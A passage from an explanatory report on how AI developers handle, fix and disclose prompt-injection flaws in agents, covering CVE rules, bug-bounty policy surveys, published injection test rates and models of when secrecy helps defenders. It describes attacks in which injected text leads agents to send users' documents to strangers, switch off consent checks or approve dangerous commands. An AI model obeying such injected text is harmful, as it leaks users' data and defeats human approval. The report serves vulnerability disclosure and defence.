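OpenAI (2025) was already a CNA when it published its policy on CVE numbers in November 2025. It generally assigns them to flaws in software it distributes, but not to "server-side issues". That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the spirit of rule 4.2.3. OpenAI could reply that it excludes these flaws because users have nothing to install, not because the product is hosted, but rule 4.2.2.2 also covers flaws that require users to assess their risk, such as one that may have caused a hosted agent to leak someone's email.

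Two other exclusions in the policy matter for agents. It covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. OpenAI's own attacking model found the resignation-letter attack on Atlas, so the policy probably did not apply to it, although the company described the attack in a blog post. The policy also excludes jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to break its developer's rules, and other problems with model behaviour. It does not mention prompt injection, so a researcher who reports an injection attack cannot tell from the policy whether the attack qualifies.

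Anthropic's scope as a CNA appears to be broader. Callahan describes it as covering the software, services and open-source projects that Anthropic develops, maintains or distributes, which would include hosted Claude products as well as Claude Code. The authoritative wording is in the CVE Program's public list of partners.

As a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), Anthropic now has to answer requests for CVE numbers and publish guidance on how it assigns them. It also gets the first chance to decide whether a flaw in its own agent should get a number. A researcher who disagrees can still publish the flaw or open a dispute, but that takes time and persistence.

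A separate scheme, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, lets leading AI companies assign numbers to some of the flaws they find in other people's software for an initial six months. A participant must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and contact the supplier. If the supplier is not a CNA, the participant can assign a number after 72 hours if nobody else has done so. Participants must not assign numbers to flaws in the products of suppliers that are CNAs, so OpenAI could not use the pilot to number a flaw in Claude Code, and Anthropic could not number one in Atlas. The pilot could still produce records for agents from smaller developers that are not CNAs.

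Where feasible, participants should also propose a fix or another way to reduce the risk. The programme encourages them to compare alternative fixes and suggest measures for users who cannot update. Under the ordinary rules, suppliers are not asked to do any of this when they publish flaws in their own products.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, it had disclosed 5,087 of them to 680 projects and knew of 629 that the projects had patched. Only 230 had CVE records. These figures don't cover flaws in Anthropic's own agents. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to other people's software, and a different policy governs most reports that outside researchers send to the company.

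### What a complete record would still leave out

A complete CVE record does not have to include test results or explain how the fix works. The rules recommend, but do not require, that it name the corrected version.

A CVE record marks each version of a product as affected, unaffected or unknown. For an AI agent, the label on a corrected version can be misleading. If retraining makes an attack succeed less often without stopping it, none of the three labels describes the reduced but remaining risk well.

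Readers can learn much more from some published records than from others. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists several. In October 2026, the software company GitLab published a record for a flaw that let a user insert text into an AI agent's instructions and possibly run commands as another user. GitLab credited one of its own employees with finding the flaw, so companies sometimes publish agent flaws they find themselves. The record lists the affected and corrected versions but describes what the attack required only as "certain conditions".

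A more instructive record, from Amazon in August, describes a flaw in one of its tools for building agents. The tool was supposed to ask a person for consent before running code, but an attacker's prompt could turn off that request by passing a particular setting through a second tool. In October, the security company VulnCheck published a record of a similar weakness in MoviePilot, an open-source media program. Malicious text on a web page could lead the model to mark a dangerous command as confirmed. Another developer could learn from either record that an agent should not be able to give itself permission.

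The MoviePilot record describes the attack in detail but lists no corrected version, so publishing such a record can help attackers more than users. Amazon's record does name a corrected version, but another developer would have to look elsewhere to learn how the fix works.

Some records link only to restricted references. *Common Weakness Enumeration*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), shows an older GitLab record for prompt injection with two references, both marked as requiring permission to read. The CVE rules again only recommend that at least one reference be open without registration.

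All of these records use the label CWE-1427, which comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of weakness types. The list is maintained by MITRE, the non-profit organisation that also helps run the CVE Program. CWE-1427 applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing that data from the developer's instructions. In principle, a developer could find every agent flaw of this kind by searching for the label.

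The label is a poor guide to how common these flaws are. GCVE listed only 19 records with it in mid-October 2026. According to the guidance that CIRCL reproduces, indirect prompt injection, in which the malicious text comes from an untrusted third party, as in the stranger's email, may need a different label. The rules also recommend CWE labels but do not require CNAs to use them. The 19 records therefore undercount even the published flaws, and nobody can use them to estimate how many remain secret.

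### Fewer independent checks on published records

For years, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) added details to each CVE record, such as a severity score and the exact products affected, so security teams did not have to rely only on what a supplier wrote. In April 2026 NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, announced that it would no longer try to analyse every record and would choose which ones to analyse based on risk.

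The volume of CVE records had become unmanageable for NIST, whose computer scientist Harold Booth says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) that "our ability to keep up is just not there". Infosecurity Magazine also reported that the analyst Jerry Gamblin was then forecasting 70,135 new records for 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. The year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*.

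The Hacker News (2026) reports that NIST no longer routinely scores a flaw's severity if the CNA has already done so. NIST also moved unanalysed records from before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", though anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a particular record.

These cuts matter for agents because the company whose product has the flaw often writes the CVE record and scores the flaw's severity. Anthropic, for example, later raised its first rating of the flaw that Tenable reported. If a company published a first rating like that in a CVE record today, NIST would not routinely check it.

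Flaws still get some outside assessment. CISA added its own brief judgment to both the GitLab and Amazon records within about a day, noting whether anyone was known to be exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack and how much control a successful attack would give them. These judgments help a security team decide what to patch first, but they do not show whether the supplier's fix works.

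NIST and CISA are both trying to improve the system. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST asked in August for ideas on redesigning the database. In September, CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records. Experts quoted in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) were sceptical, partly because the plan did not deal with the identifiers that link a record to particular software. Without better identifiers, a company that uses several AI agents may struggle to tell which of them a new record concerns.

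## Surveys of what AI developers accept, report and publish

The cases described so far involve only a few companies. Two groups of researchers have looked more widely at the rules AI companies set for people who report flaws and the forms those people have to fill in. Both studies concern the information companies receive. To find out what companies tell the public afterwards, a reader has to go through their security posts and their system cards, the long safety documents that accompany new models.

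### Companies with no way to report a flaw

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies whose products rely heavily on AI. They found the companies in product directories for nine AI categories, published by the market research firm Gartner. For each company, they searched the main bug bounty platforms, the web, the company's own site and its security.txt file, which is a standard file that tells researchers where to send reports.

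The survey found no reporting channel at 96 of the 264 companies (36%), not even an email address for security problems. Another 21 gave only a contact address. About 16% accepted reports under a written policy but paid nothing, and 40% ran a bug bounty.

Only 8% of the companies that make the underlying models lacked a channel for reporting flaws, compared with 68% of the companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find those platforms harder to reach than an app on the open internet, which would make the gap less dangerous. The researchers may also have overlooked some channels. But someone trying to report a flaw would probably have overlooked the same ones, and a company that never learns of a flaw cannot fix it or warn anyone about it.

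Of the companies surveyed, 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Most of the other companies with a channel left AI out of their policies. Seven explicitly refused reports about AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant passages into 422 units and sorted them by topic. Two of them sorted the same 100 units separately and mostly agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the results should not depend much on one person's reading.

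### Why companies accept prompt injection more often than jailbreaks

Companies mentioned prompt injection 14 times in these policies and accepted reports of it in 10 of those cases (71%). They mentioned jailbreaks 11 times and accepted reports of them in only 3. At most 10 of the 264 companies explicitly invited reports of prompt injection, so the 71% acceptance rate is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

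Piao and colleagues also collected the reasons companies gave for excluding AI flaws of any kind. Eight companies wanted more evidence of harm than such reports usually contain, and seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a model. Five objected that researchers could not reproduce the problem reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they had no way to patch it. OpenAI, for example, wrote that such issues often "cannot be fixed directly".

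Google objected more specifically that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This probably explains much of the difference. Jailbreaking a model gives the user an answer that its developer wanted to withhold, but a stranger who emails hidden instructions to someone else's agent can get that person's tax documents. Several of the other objections apply equally to prompt injection, since an attack that works in one run may fail in the next.

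A company can give the same reasons for publishing nothing after a fix. GitHub's policy accepts some AI problems as a "security/usability trade-off", and the company similarly told Guan that the weakness in its Copilot agent was an architectural limitation.

Researchers may get more reports accepted if they describe what an attack achieved before explaining the technique. When companies defined an AI flaw by the security goal it defeats, such as keeping one customer from seeing another's data, they accepted it 91% of the time. A report headed "agent sends tax documents to a stranger" may therefore have a better chance of acceptance than one headed "prompt injection".

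### What the policies promise about publication

About half of the 168 companies with a policy or contact address gave any guidance on disclosure (56% of those that mentioned AI and 50% of the others). The companies that gave guidance make up about a third of all 264. Such guidance usually covers when the person who reported a flaw may publish it, but it does not commit the company to publishing anything.

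Two-thirds of the companies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, compared with 18% of the others. Outside researchers may not publish anything about a silent fix if they fear a lawsuit.

The figures describe policies as of around August 2025. At least 20 companies revised their rules on AI flaws in 2024, and more than 15 did so in the first eight months of 2025, so some of the policies have probably changed since then.

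### What happens to a report after a company receives it

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Four belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the rest to security coordinators such as CERT/CC, public databases of AI incidents and similar bodies. The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, nine of whom worked for AI developers.

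OpenAI's bug bounty form has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. A short form encourages people to report, but developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version and how the reporter accessed it, for example through a website or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. This omission is serious for agents because the same model can be safe in one harness and vulnerable in another.

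The most important finding for rival developers is that organisations do not by default pass on the reports they receive. Eight of the 12 systems, including the bug bounties of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had some arrangement for coordinating with others. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. They think competition discourages sharing. This is consistent with Guan's case, in which the researchers had to report one weakness to three companies separately, over almost four months.

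To spare reporters this work, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a form that can send one report to several organisations. A researcher who finds that the stranger's email works against agents from three developers would first answer yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. If the report involves abuse material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

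The researcher then names the affected models and describes the attack. Only 6 of up to 30 fields are compulsory. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a structured file that other organisations' software can read, and uses the named models to list recipients. In this case the list would include all three developers, security coordinators and incident databases. The researcher chooses who gets the report, and FLARE-AI sends it through a software connection or to an official email address. The researcher can also download the file and send it manually, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

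A form like this could have saved months in a case like Guan's, but only if the reporter already suspected that other companies' agents had the same weakness. It also does not address flaws that developers find themselves. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. They warn that collecting information about unrepaired flaws in one place could attract attackers, which is one reason the system does not store reports centrally.

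### What four developers publish about prompt injection

The table shows which of the five pieces of information described earlier appear in recent documents from four developers, excluding CVE records and advisories. The entries for Google and Meta rely on comparisons that VentureBeat published in the first half of 2026, so either company may have released more since.

| Document | That a flaw existed | Versions or dates | How the fix works | Test results | Attack text |
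|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 system card | No individual flaws | Results for each model | Outline of two safeguards | Rates for coding, computer use and browsing | None |
| OpenAI, Atlas post | One new class of attacks | No dates of exposure | Outline | None | One attack demonstrated |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra system card | No individual flaws | Results for each model | Outline of the training method | Internal and external rates | None |
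| Google, Gemini 3 documents | No individual flaws | Comparison with earlier models | General mention of mitigations | No rates | None |
| Meta, LlamaFirewall | No individual flaws | None | Two named tools | Rates on a public benchmark | The benchmark's test cases |

None of these documents connects a particular repaired flaw with a test of the repair. OpenAI's Atlas post describes a flaw and its fix but gives no test results, while the system cards do not identify which repairs produced the results they report. A rival developer can learn from Anthropic's card that Claude Opus 5 resists attacks better than its predecessor, but not which attacks to try on its own agent.

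The Atlas post comes closest to a public account of one fix. OpenAI says that its attacking model used some strategies that had not appeared in tests with human attackers or in reports from outsiders, and that the model could steer the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI retrains the agent and also uses records of such attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt.

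OpenAI published the resignation-letter example to help users and researchers understand this new class of attack, but described the class only through that example. It wrote that it was finding new attack strategies before they appeared in the wild, which suggests that it knew of no victims, but it did not describe how it had checked. Another developer could copy OpenAI's general method at considerable expense, but could not easily test its own agent for the same weakness.

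Anthropic publishes the most detailed test results. When it released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it reported a browser test in which professional testers made 10 attempts in each of 129 simulated environments. Without safeguards and with extended thinking turned on, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 81 environments. The later Claude Opus 5 reduced the rate to 3.7%, with successes in 11 environments. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that Anthropic's November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection, so these results are not the company's latest.

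VentureBeat pointed out that 31.5% was the highest prompt injection figure any leading developer had published that spring, but that the others had published nothing comparable. A company that publishes its results can therefore look worse than one that does not. The 31.5% figure was measured without safeguards, and Anthropic's own browser products always run some. With the full set of safeguards, the rate was 0.5%. Businesses that connect to the model directly through Anthropic's API do not get those safeguards automatically, so the higher figure may be more relevant to them.

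OpenAI has begun to publish more. In April 2026, its system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for the model's resistance to known attacks through connectors, which link it to outside services. The score was 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, covers more kinds of attack and includes an outside evaluation. Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect injections in OpenAI's internal test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

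Google's documents for Gemini 3 describe the model as having "increased resistance to prompt injections", but according to VentureBeat they give no absolute success rates. Meta has published rates for LlamaFirewall, a set of protective tools that developers can put around a model. On a public benchmark of 97 tasks, two of the tools together reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. These figures help developers who want to use the tools, but they do not show how well any finished Meta product resists attack.

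### Why the rates cannot be compared across developers

Two tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the choice of attacks can affect the results. Anthropic and OpenAI both used attacks from competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, and both estimated how often an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts. Anthropic reported 20.0% and OpenAI reported 27.0%. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks, while OpenAI used 1,810, including some from a later competition. OpenAI may also have tested a later version of the model.

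By the same measure, Anthropic reported 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI reported 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's set of attacks seems to have been harder, so these figures don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant.

Safeguards also complicate the comparison. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include some. Any such safeguards would favour the competitors, so they cannot explain why Anthropic's models did better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was at a disadvantage because participants in the original competition had attacked it directly, and Anthropic warns that this model's result is not comparable with the others.

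The way a company counts successes can change the headline figure even more. In Anthropic's coding test, an adaptive attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but the attacker got through at least once in 13 of the scenarios, or 32.5%. The per-attempt rate is more useful for estimating the danger from a single malicious web page, and the per-scenario rate for estimating what a persistent attacker could do. OpenAI's internal score is the share of attacks that fail, so a higher number is better, and a careless reader could mistake it for an attack success rate.

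These rates do not measure the chance that an ordinary user will fall victim to an attack. Anthropic chose browser environments in which the agent always sees the attack, and it let the attacker practise on the test scenarios in its coding and computer-use tests. Real attackers usually cannot practise this way, and repeated attempts may expose them.

Even one company's results can be hard to follow over time. Anthropic stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models were close to a perfect score, and OpenAI dropped its connector test for the same reason. Both decisions make sense, but they leave outsiders without a continuous record. The newer Gray Swan benchmark could help, because several developers and the British and American government AI institutes helped build it, but only if the developers use the same attacks, the same number of attempts and similar safeguards.

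### The reasons developers give for withholding detail

Before releasing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic asked another of its models to review a draft of the system card's section on alignment, which covers whether the model behaves as its developer intends. In its instructions for the review, which it later published, Anthropic gave some of its reasons for limiting what it discloses. It did not want to "call undue attention to misuse vectors", which is a security reason, or to reveal "competitively sensitive information", which is a commercial one. It also did not want to publish claims it could not support. The instructions did not concern prompt injection, but Anthropic probably weighs similar considerations when writing the rest of the card.

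Anthropic also appears to be formalizing its rules on withholding information. Its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers severe risks and not everyday product flaws, lists the scope of redactions among recent changes to the company's safety policy.

OpenAI described a security benefit of secrecy in its Atlas post. Its attacking model can read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outside users, and the company believes this gives it an "asymmetric advantage" over attackers. OpenAI did not say it hides the reasoning for this purpose, and it may have other motives. Outside researchers who want to test the agent are at the same disadvantage as attackers.

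Google gives a commercial reason for accepting reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers. Piao and colleagues report that the company describes a model's architecture and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as sensitive intellectual property. That could justify keeping the details of a retrained model secret, but it hardly justifies hiding the dates when an agent was vulnerable, because a competitor learns almost nothing about the model from them.

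Neither OpenAI's post nor Anthropic's instructions mention a legal reason. Possible ones include confidentiality clauses in customer contracts and fear of lawsuits from users whose data leaked. Without a statement from a developer, outsiders can't tell how much such concerns influence its decisions.

### Practice that the documents do not show

A company's written policy may not match what it does. When Piao and colleagues examined the policy of Cursor, which makes a coding agent, it did not mention AI flaws. But Cursor had fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection, and had published an advisory about it.

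Companies that encourage reports of AI flaws may still not publish them. The researchers placed Google and Anthropic among the nine companies that most actively encouraged such reports, yet both paid for reports about their coding agents without issuing an advisory.

Ten companies in the study ran private bug bounties, whose rules only invited researchers could see. Piao and colleagues also could not see what companies found in their own testing, and they note that public records may miss technical flaws because companies fix them quietly.

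Private exchanges between companies are equally hard to see. The developers who helped build the Gray Swan benchmark were cooperating on attacks against one another's models, and none of the 12 reporting systems would have recorded that cooperation. A conversation between two companies' security teams would be even harder to detect.

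## Theoretical models of when secrecy helps defenders

Because so many fixes and exchanges are not public, nobody can count the cases in which secrecy helped or hurt. Researchers have instead modelled the effects of secrecy under stated assumptions. Most of these models predate AI agents and concern ciphers, ordinary software or published research. Much of their disagreement comes from different assumptions about how well a defence works once attackers know about it and how quickly other defenders can copy it.

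### Defences that survive being known

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, traces the debate to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should depend on no secret except its key, which users can change.

*Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), explains that this principle, often shortened to "no security through obscurity", concerns which secrets to rely on and does not ban secrets altogether. Keys make better secrets than designs because users can have different keys in different places, which limits the damage when one leaks. Designers can also calculate how long an attacker would need to guess a random key, but they can't do this for a design. Militaries break the rule when they have no alternative,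 as when a navy hides a troopship's route because it cannot encrypt the ship.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an agent developer should build fixes that still work once attackers learn about them. The principle does not require the developer to publish its fixes, nor does it imply that publishing a flaw is harmless while other companies' agents still have it.

Some defences for the email agent pass this test and others fail. If the harness sends mail only to approved addresses, an attacker who knows this still cannot have the tax documents sent to an outside address. If a filter blocks certain phrases, an attacker who knows the phrases can avoid them. A trained classifier falls in between, because knowing that it exists helps an attacker only a little, but having a copy to practise on helps a lot. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the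 example of Grover, an AI model that writes fake news articles. When Grover's developers removed the articles a detector caught, the detector had more trouble with the rest until they trained it on many new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make a detector freely available.

In a 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire compares a hidden pit with a hidden camera. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees the fall learns where it is and can tell others. The defender can restore the surprise by digging new pits between attacks. A camera reveals nothing when it records someone, so it can stay secret through many attacks.

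A secret filter on the email agent resembles the pit, because an attacker can send a thousand differently worded emails and see which ones bring back documents. Retraining the model may change which emails succeed, but attackers can then test the new version. Monitoring that records suspicious behaviour without blocking it is closer to the camera, and so is OpenAI's private access to its agent's reasoning. Developers have a better case for keeping such monitoring secret than for hiding a filter that attackers can test repeatedly.

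### Swire's conditions for disclosure

Swire developed these ideas into a general model in a 2004 article. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the model distinguishes four cases based on how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a little** | Public domain | Open source |
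| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

Different pieces of information about an agent's fix belong in different cells. The dates when a hosted agent was exposed fall under open source, the text of an attack that still works on rivals' agents falls under information sharing, and details of hidden monitoring fall under military secrecy.

Swire argues that supporters of openness rely on three assumptions: that disclosure hardly helps attackers, that it improves the design of defences, and that it spreads good defences to other people. Any of them can fail. He concludes that disclosure is most useful when many third parties need the information, there is no way to inform only the friendly ones, and nobody has the authority to make them act.

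Agent developers meet these conditions only in part. The largest companies know one another and could privately share details of an attack. Nobody has a list of all the small businesses that run downloaded models on their own computers, so a public notice may be the only way to warn them. No company can order a rival to fix its agent.

The model also requires an estimate of how much attackers learn from each attempt. In *Swire on Disclosure*, the security expert Adam Shostack (2004) objected that this is harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and that defenders who guess too low will keep relying on secrets that attackers have already worked out. He added that nobody knows how efficiently attackers trade information in underground markets. In reply, Swire agreed that the estimate was often difficult.

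A company's preference for secrecy is weak evidence that secrecy improves security. A later article by Swire, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates the security motive from the wish to beat competitors. A developer could have both motives for hiding how it retrained a model.

### Anderson's proof that openness can help both sides equally

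Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) proves that, under certain assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. A system is open in this sense if people can easily examine it for flaws, for example because its source code is public.

The proof starts from the fact that testers find the most common bugs first. They will probably find a bug that causes a failure every ten minutes within an hour, but they may take years to find one that causes a failure every million hours. A large system has bugs ranging from common to very rare. Anderson shows that after t hours of testing and repair, the remaining bugs cause failures at a rate of about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the amount of testing therefore halves the failure rate.

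Now suppose that closing the system makes every bug λ times harder to find. If this affects only attackers, their success rate falls to K/(λt). But if testers also work without the source code, they do only 1/λ as much effective testing, and the bugs they miss would cause failures λ times as often. If λ is 5, for example, attackers search a fifth as efficiently, but the remaining bugs would otherwise cause failures five times as often. The two effects cancel, so attackers succeed at the original rate of K/t.

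Insiders can test a closed system with full access, but Anderson argues that outsiders' testing soon outweighs theirs even if λ is 100, because a large product has dozens of paid testers and perhaps tens of thousands of outside ones. This argument may be weaker for AI agents, because automated attackers such as OpenAI's could make insiders' testing a much larger share of the total.

The result also assumes that there are many independent bugs, that people discover them at random, and that developers fix each one as soon as it is found. Prompt injection violates at least two of these assumptions, because many successful attacks exploit the same underlying weakness and developers often cannot remove it. Anderson gives an example of what can happen when flaws are related. Banks used special processors for about 20 years to protect cash machine PINs, and few outsiders paid attention to them.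 After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The obscurity that had protected the processors for years had also kept the banks from learning how fragile the technology was.

Attackers have an advantage when a system has a very large number of rare flaws. In Anderson's extreme case, a system has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours on average to find. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours has about a one in 1,000 chance of finding that particular bug. An agent's developer may be in a similar position if it tries to block each wording of an injected instruction individually, because the possible wordings are endless.

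Anderson's result describes the long run, so it doesn't show whether a developer should announce a particular fix this week. He notes that most attacks on networks at the time used flaws that suppliers had already published and fixed, because many users had not installed the fixes. Eric Rescorla, whose argument Anderson reports, concluded from this that if flaws are plentiful and independent, removing one hardly improves the repaired software, while disclosing it makes unrepaired copies trivial to attack. Arora, Telang and Xu argued for faster disclosure or greater legal liability for suppliers.

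Their argument matters because suppliers may do little without pressure. Anderson recalls one supplier that spent a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame for the flaw.

### Why publication may favour attackers more in AI

In 2019, OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, and critics of the delay borrowed arguments for disclosure from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe later accepted that those arguments often work for software, because suppliers can usually write a complete fix within weeks and distribute it cheaply, and attackers might well find the flaw anyway. They doubted that AI research usually meets these conditions.

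Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. One reason is that AI can exploit social habits, which are hard to change. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop trusting a familiar voice. Detecting the fake might require surveillance of ordinary calls. Another reason is that the defenders are sometimes large technology companies that could have made the discovery themselves, so they learn less from publication than attackers do.

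They were writing about the misuse of AI research, so their conclusion applies only partly to fixes for agents. Their concern applies more to prompt injection than to ordinary programming errors in the harness. The case for publication is stronger for hosted agents, because a fix reaches every user at once.

Their framework also helps decide which details to release. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the information but could not have discovered it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made attack text extends that zone to attackers with almost no skill, while an outline of a fix mainly helps people who can build the fix.

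They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The same test applies to keeping fixes secret. One secret fix may do other developers very little harm, but if every developer keeps every fix secret, each has to discover all the flaws alone.

### Whether a single attack prompt teaches defenders anything

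The security researcher Michael Bargury made a more radical argument in April 2025, in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*. He thinks AI companies are wrong to ask researchers to report successful injections privately, as they would a software flaw. In his view, blocking one prompt hardly protects users, because someone will find another, often on the same day. Calling the flaw "fixed" then gives defenders false confidence.

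Bargury would treat prompt injection like malware. When security teams find a new virus, they publish a hash, a short fingerprint of the malicious file, so that others can recognise it, rather than privately reporting the virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. He would reserve vulnerability disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, such as giving it more power than its developer realised. Joseph Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, also wants developers to fix the architecture where they can, though he makes an exception for some agents. For example, if an agent reviews security logs and text in a log causes it to ignore a real threat, the only remedy may be for a person to check every alert.

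Bargury's argument does not support confidential fixes, because he wants the public to see successful attacks and judge how much risk they accept when they use a powerful agent. His comparison with malware also has a weakness, because a hash can identify a malware file without giving anyone a working copy, while a hash of an injected prompt would match only that exact wording. Publishing enough of the prompt to be useful would also publish the attack.

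The best reply is that defenders can learn from an example as well as block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They want developers to share attacks and mitigations regularly, and an independent organisation to alert all affected companies under a limited embargo. Many researchers cannot help today because OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for the most dangerous jailbreaks impose confidentiality agreements that do not clearly allow them to report a jailbreak to a second company. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks does allow this.

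Barton-Cooper and Gleave discuss jailbreaks, and a method that works on jailbreaks may work less well on instructions hidden in an email. Daniel Miessler argues more broadly in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* that defenders benefit from understanding real attacks even when they cannot stop all of them.

Bargury is probably right about a developer that only adds each reported phrase to a list. But if the developer uses the stranger's email to find a missing limit on recipients, or to train a classifier that catches many variations, rivals could learn a lot from the same email. The dispute depends on how far a defence built from one example generalises, which experiments can measure.

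### A worked example with five rivals

This example uses invented numbers to show how these considerations interact. One developer has fixed a flaw that five rivals' agents also have. If the developer keeps the flaw secret, attackers find it at a rate of a = 0.1 a month, an average wait of ten months, and each rival finds and repairs it at d = 0.2 a month, an average of five months. If the developer publishes the flaw and the fix, attackers become able to use the information at a rate of b a month, and each rival makes the repair at p = 4 a month, an average of about a week. All the rates are constant.

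If the fix is kept secret, a rival is twice as likely as the attackers to find the flaw in any given week, so the chance that attackers are first is a/(a + d), or one in three. After publication, that chance is b/(b + p). Publication is better for the rivals when b/p is less than a/d. Here that means b must be below 2, so attackers must take more than half a month on average to turn the publication into a working attack.

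| Developer's choice | Attackers' monthly rate | Rivals' monthly repair rate | Rivals that attackers reach first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.67 of 5 |
| Publication, slower attackers | 1 | 4 | 1.0 of 5 |
| Publication, faster attackers | 8 | 4 | 3.33 of 5 |
| Private sharing with all five | 0.1 | 4 | 0.12 of 5 |
| Private sharing with three | 0.1 | 4 for three, 0.2 for two | 0.74 of 5 |

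Private sharing with everyone does best by a wide margin, because it speeds up the rivals without helping the attackers. Even if leaks raised the attackers' rate, it would still be better than silence as long as that rate stayed below 2. When the developer shares with only three rivals, the two left out account for 0.67 of the 0.74. A closed group may therefore protect its members very well while companies outside it face most of the remaining danger.

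Whether attackers must find the flaw separately in each product affects the risk of a widespread failure but not the averages. If they must search separately, the chance under silence that they reach none of the five rivals first is about 13%. If one discovery works against all five, that chance rises to about 37%, but attackers are also more likely to reach several rivals at once.

The table counts a rival as lost if attackers reach it before it repairs the flaw. This suits attacks that steal access keys in a single attempt. If harm accumulates gradually, length of exposure is a better measure, and the result changes. During the first year of silence, the average rival spends 1.3 months unrepaired while attackers know the flaw. After publication, it spends only about five days exposed, even with the faster attackers, who reach more rivals before repair but have little time to exploit them.

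The example leaves out people whose data has already leaked, whom private sharing does not help.

### What changes when the assumptions fail

If the fix is only partial, attackers who learn the attack can keep using it on repaired agents, so publication does lasting harm. This can be measured by counting the months in which attackers know the attack, with less weight on those after the repair. With a fix that removes 90% of the attack's success, the average rival's exposure in the first year is equivalent to 1.7 unprotected months under silence and 1.1 after publication with b = 1. With a fix that removes only half, the figures are 3.2 and 5.5. The two policies lead to equal exposure when the fix removes about 83%. Private sharing with all five leads to less exposure than either policy, at 0.5 months for the stronger fix and 2.5 for the weaker one.

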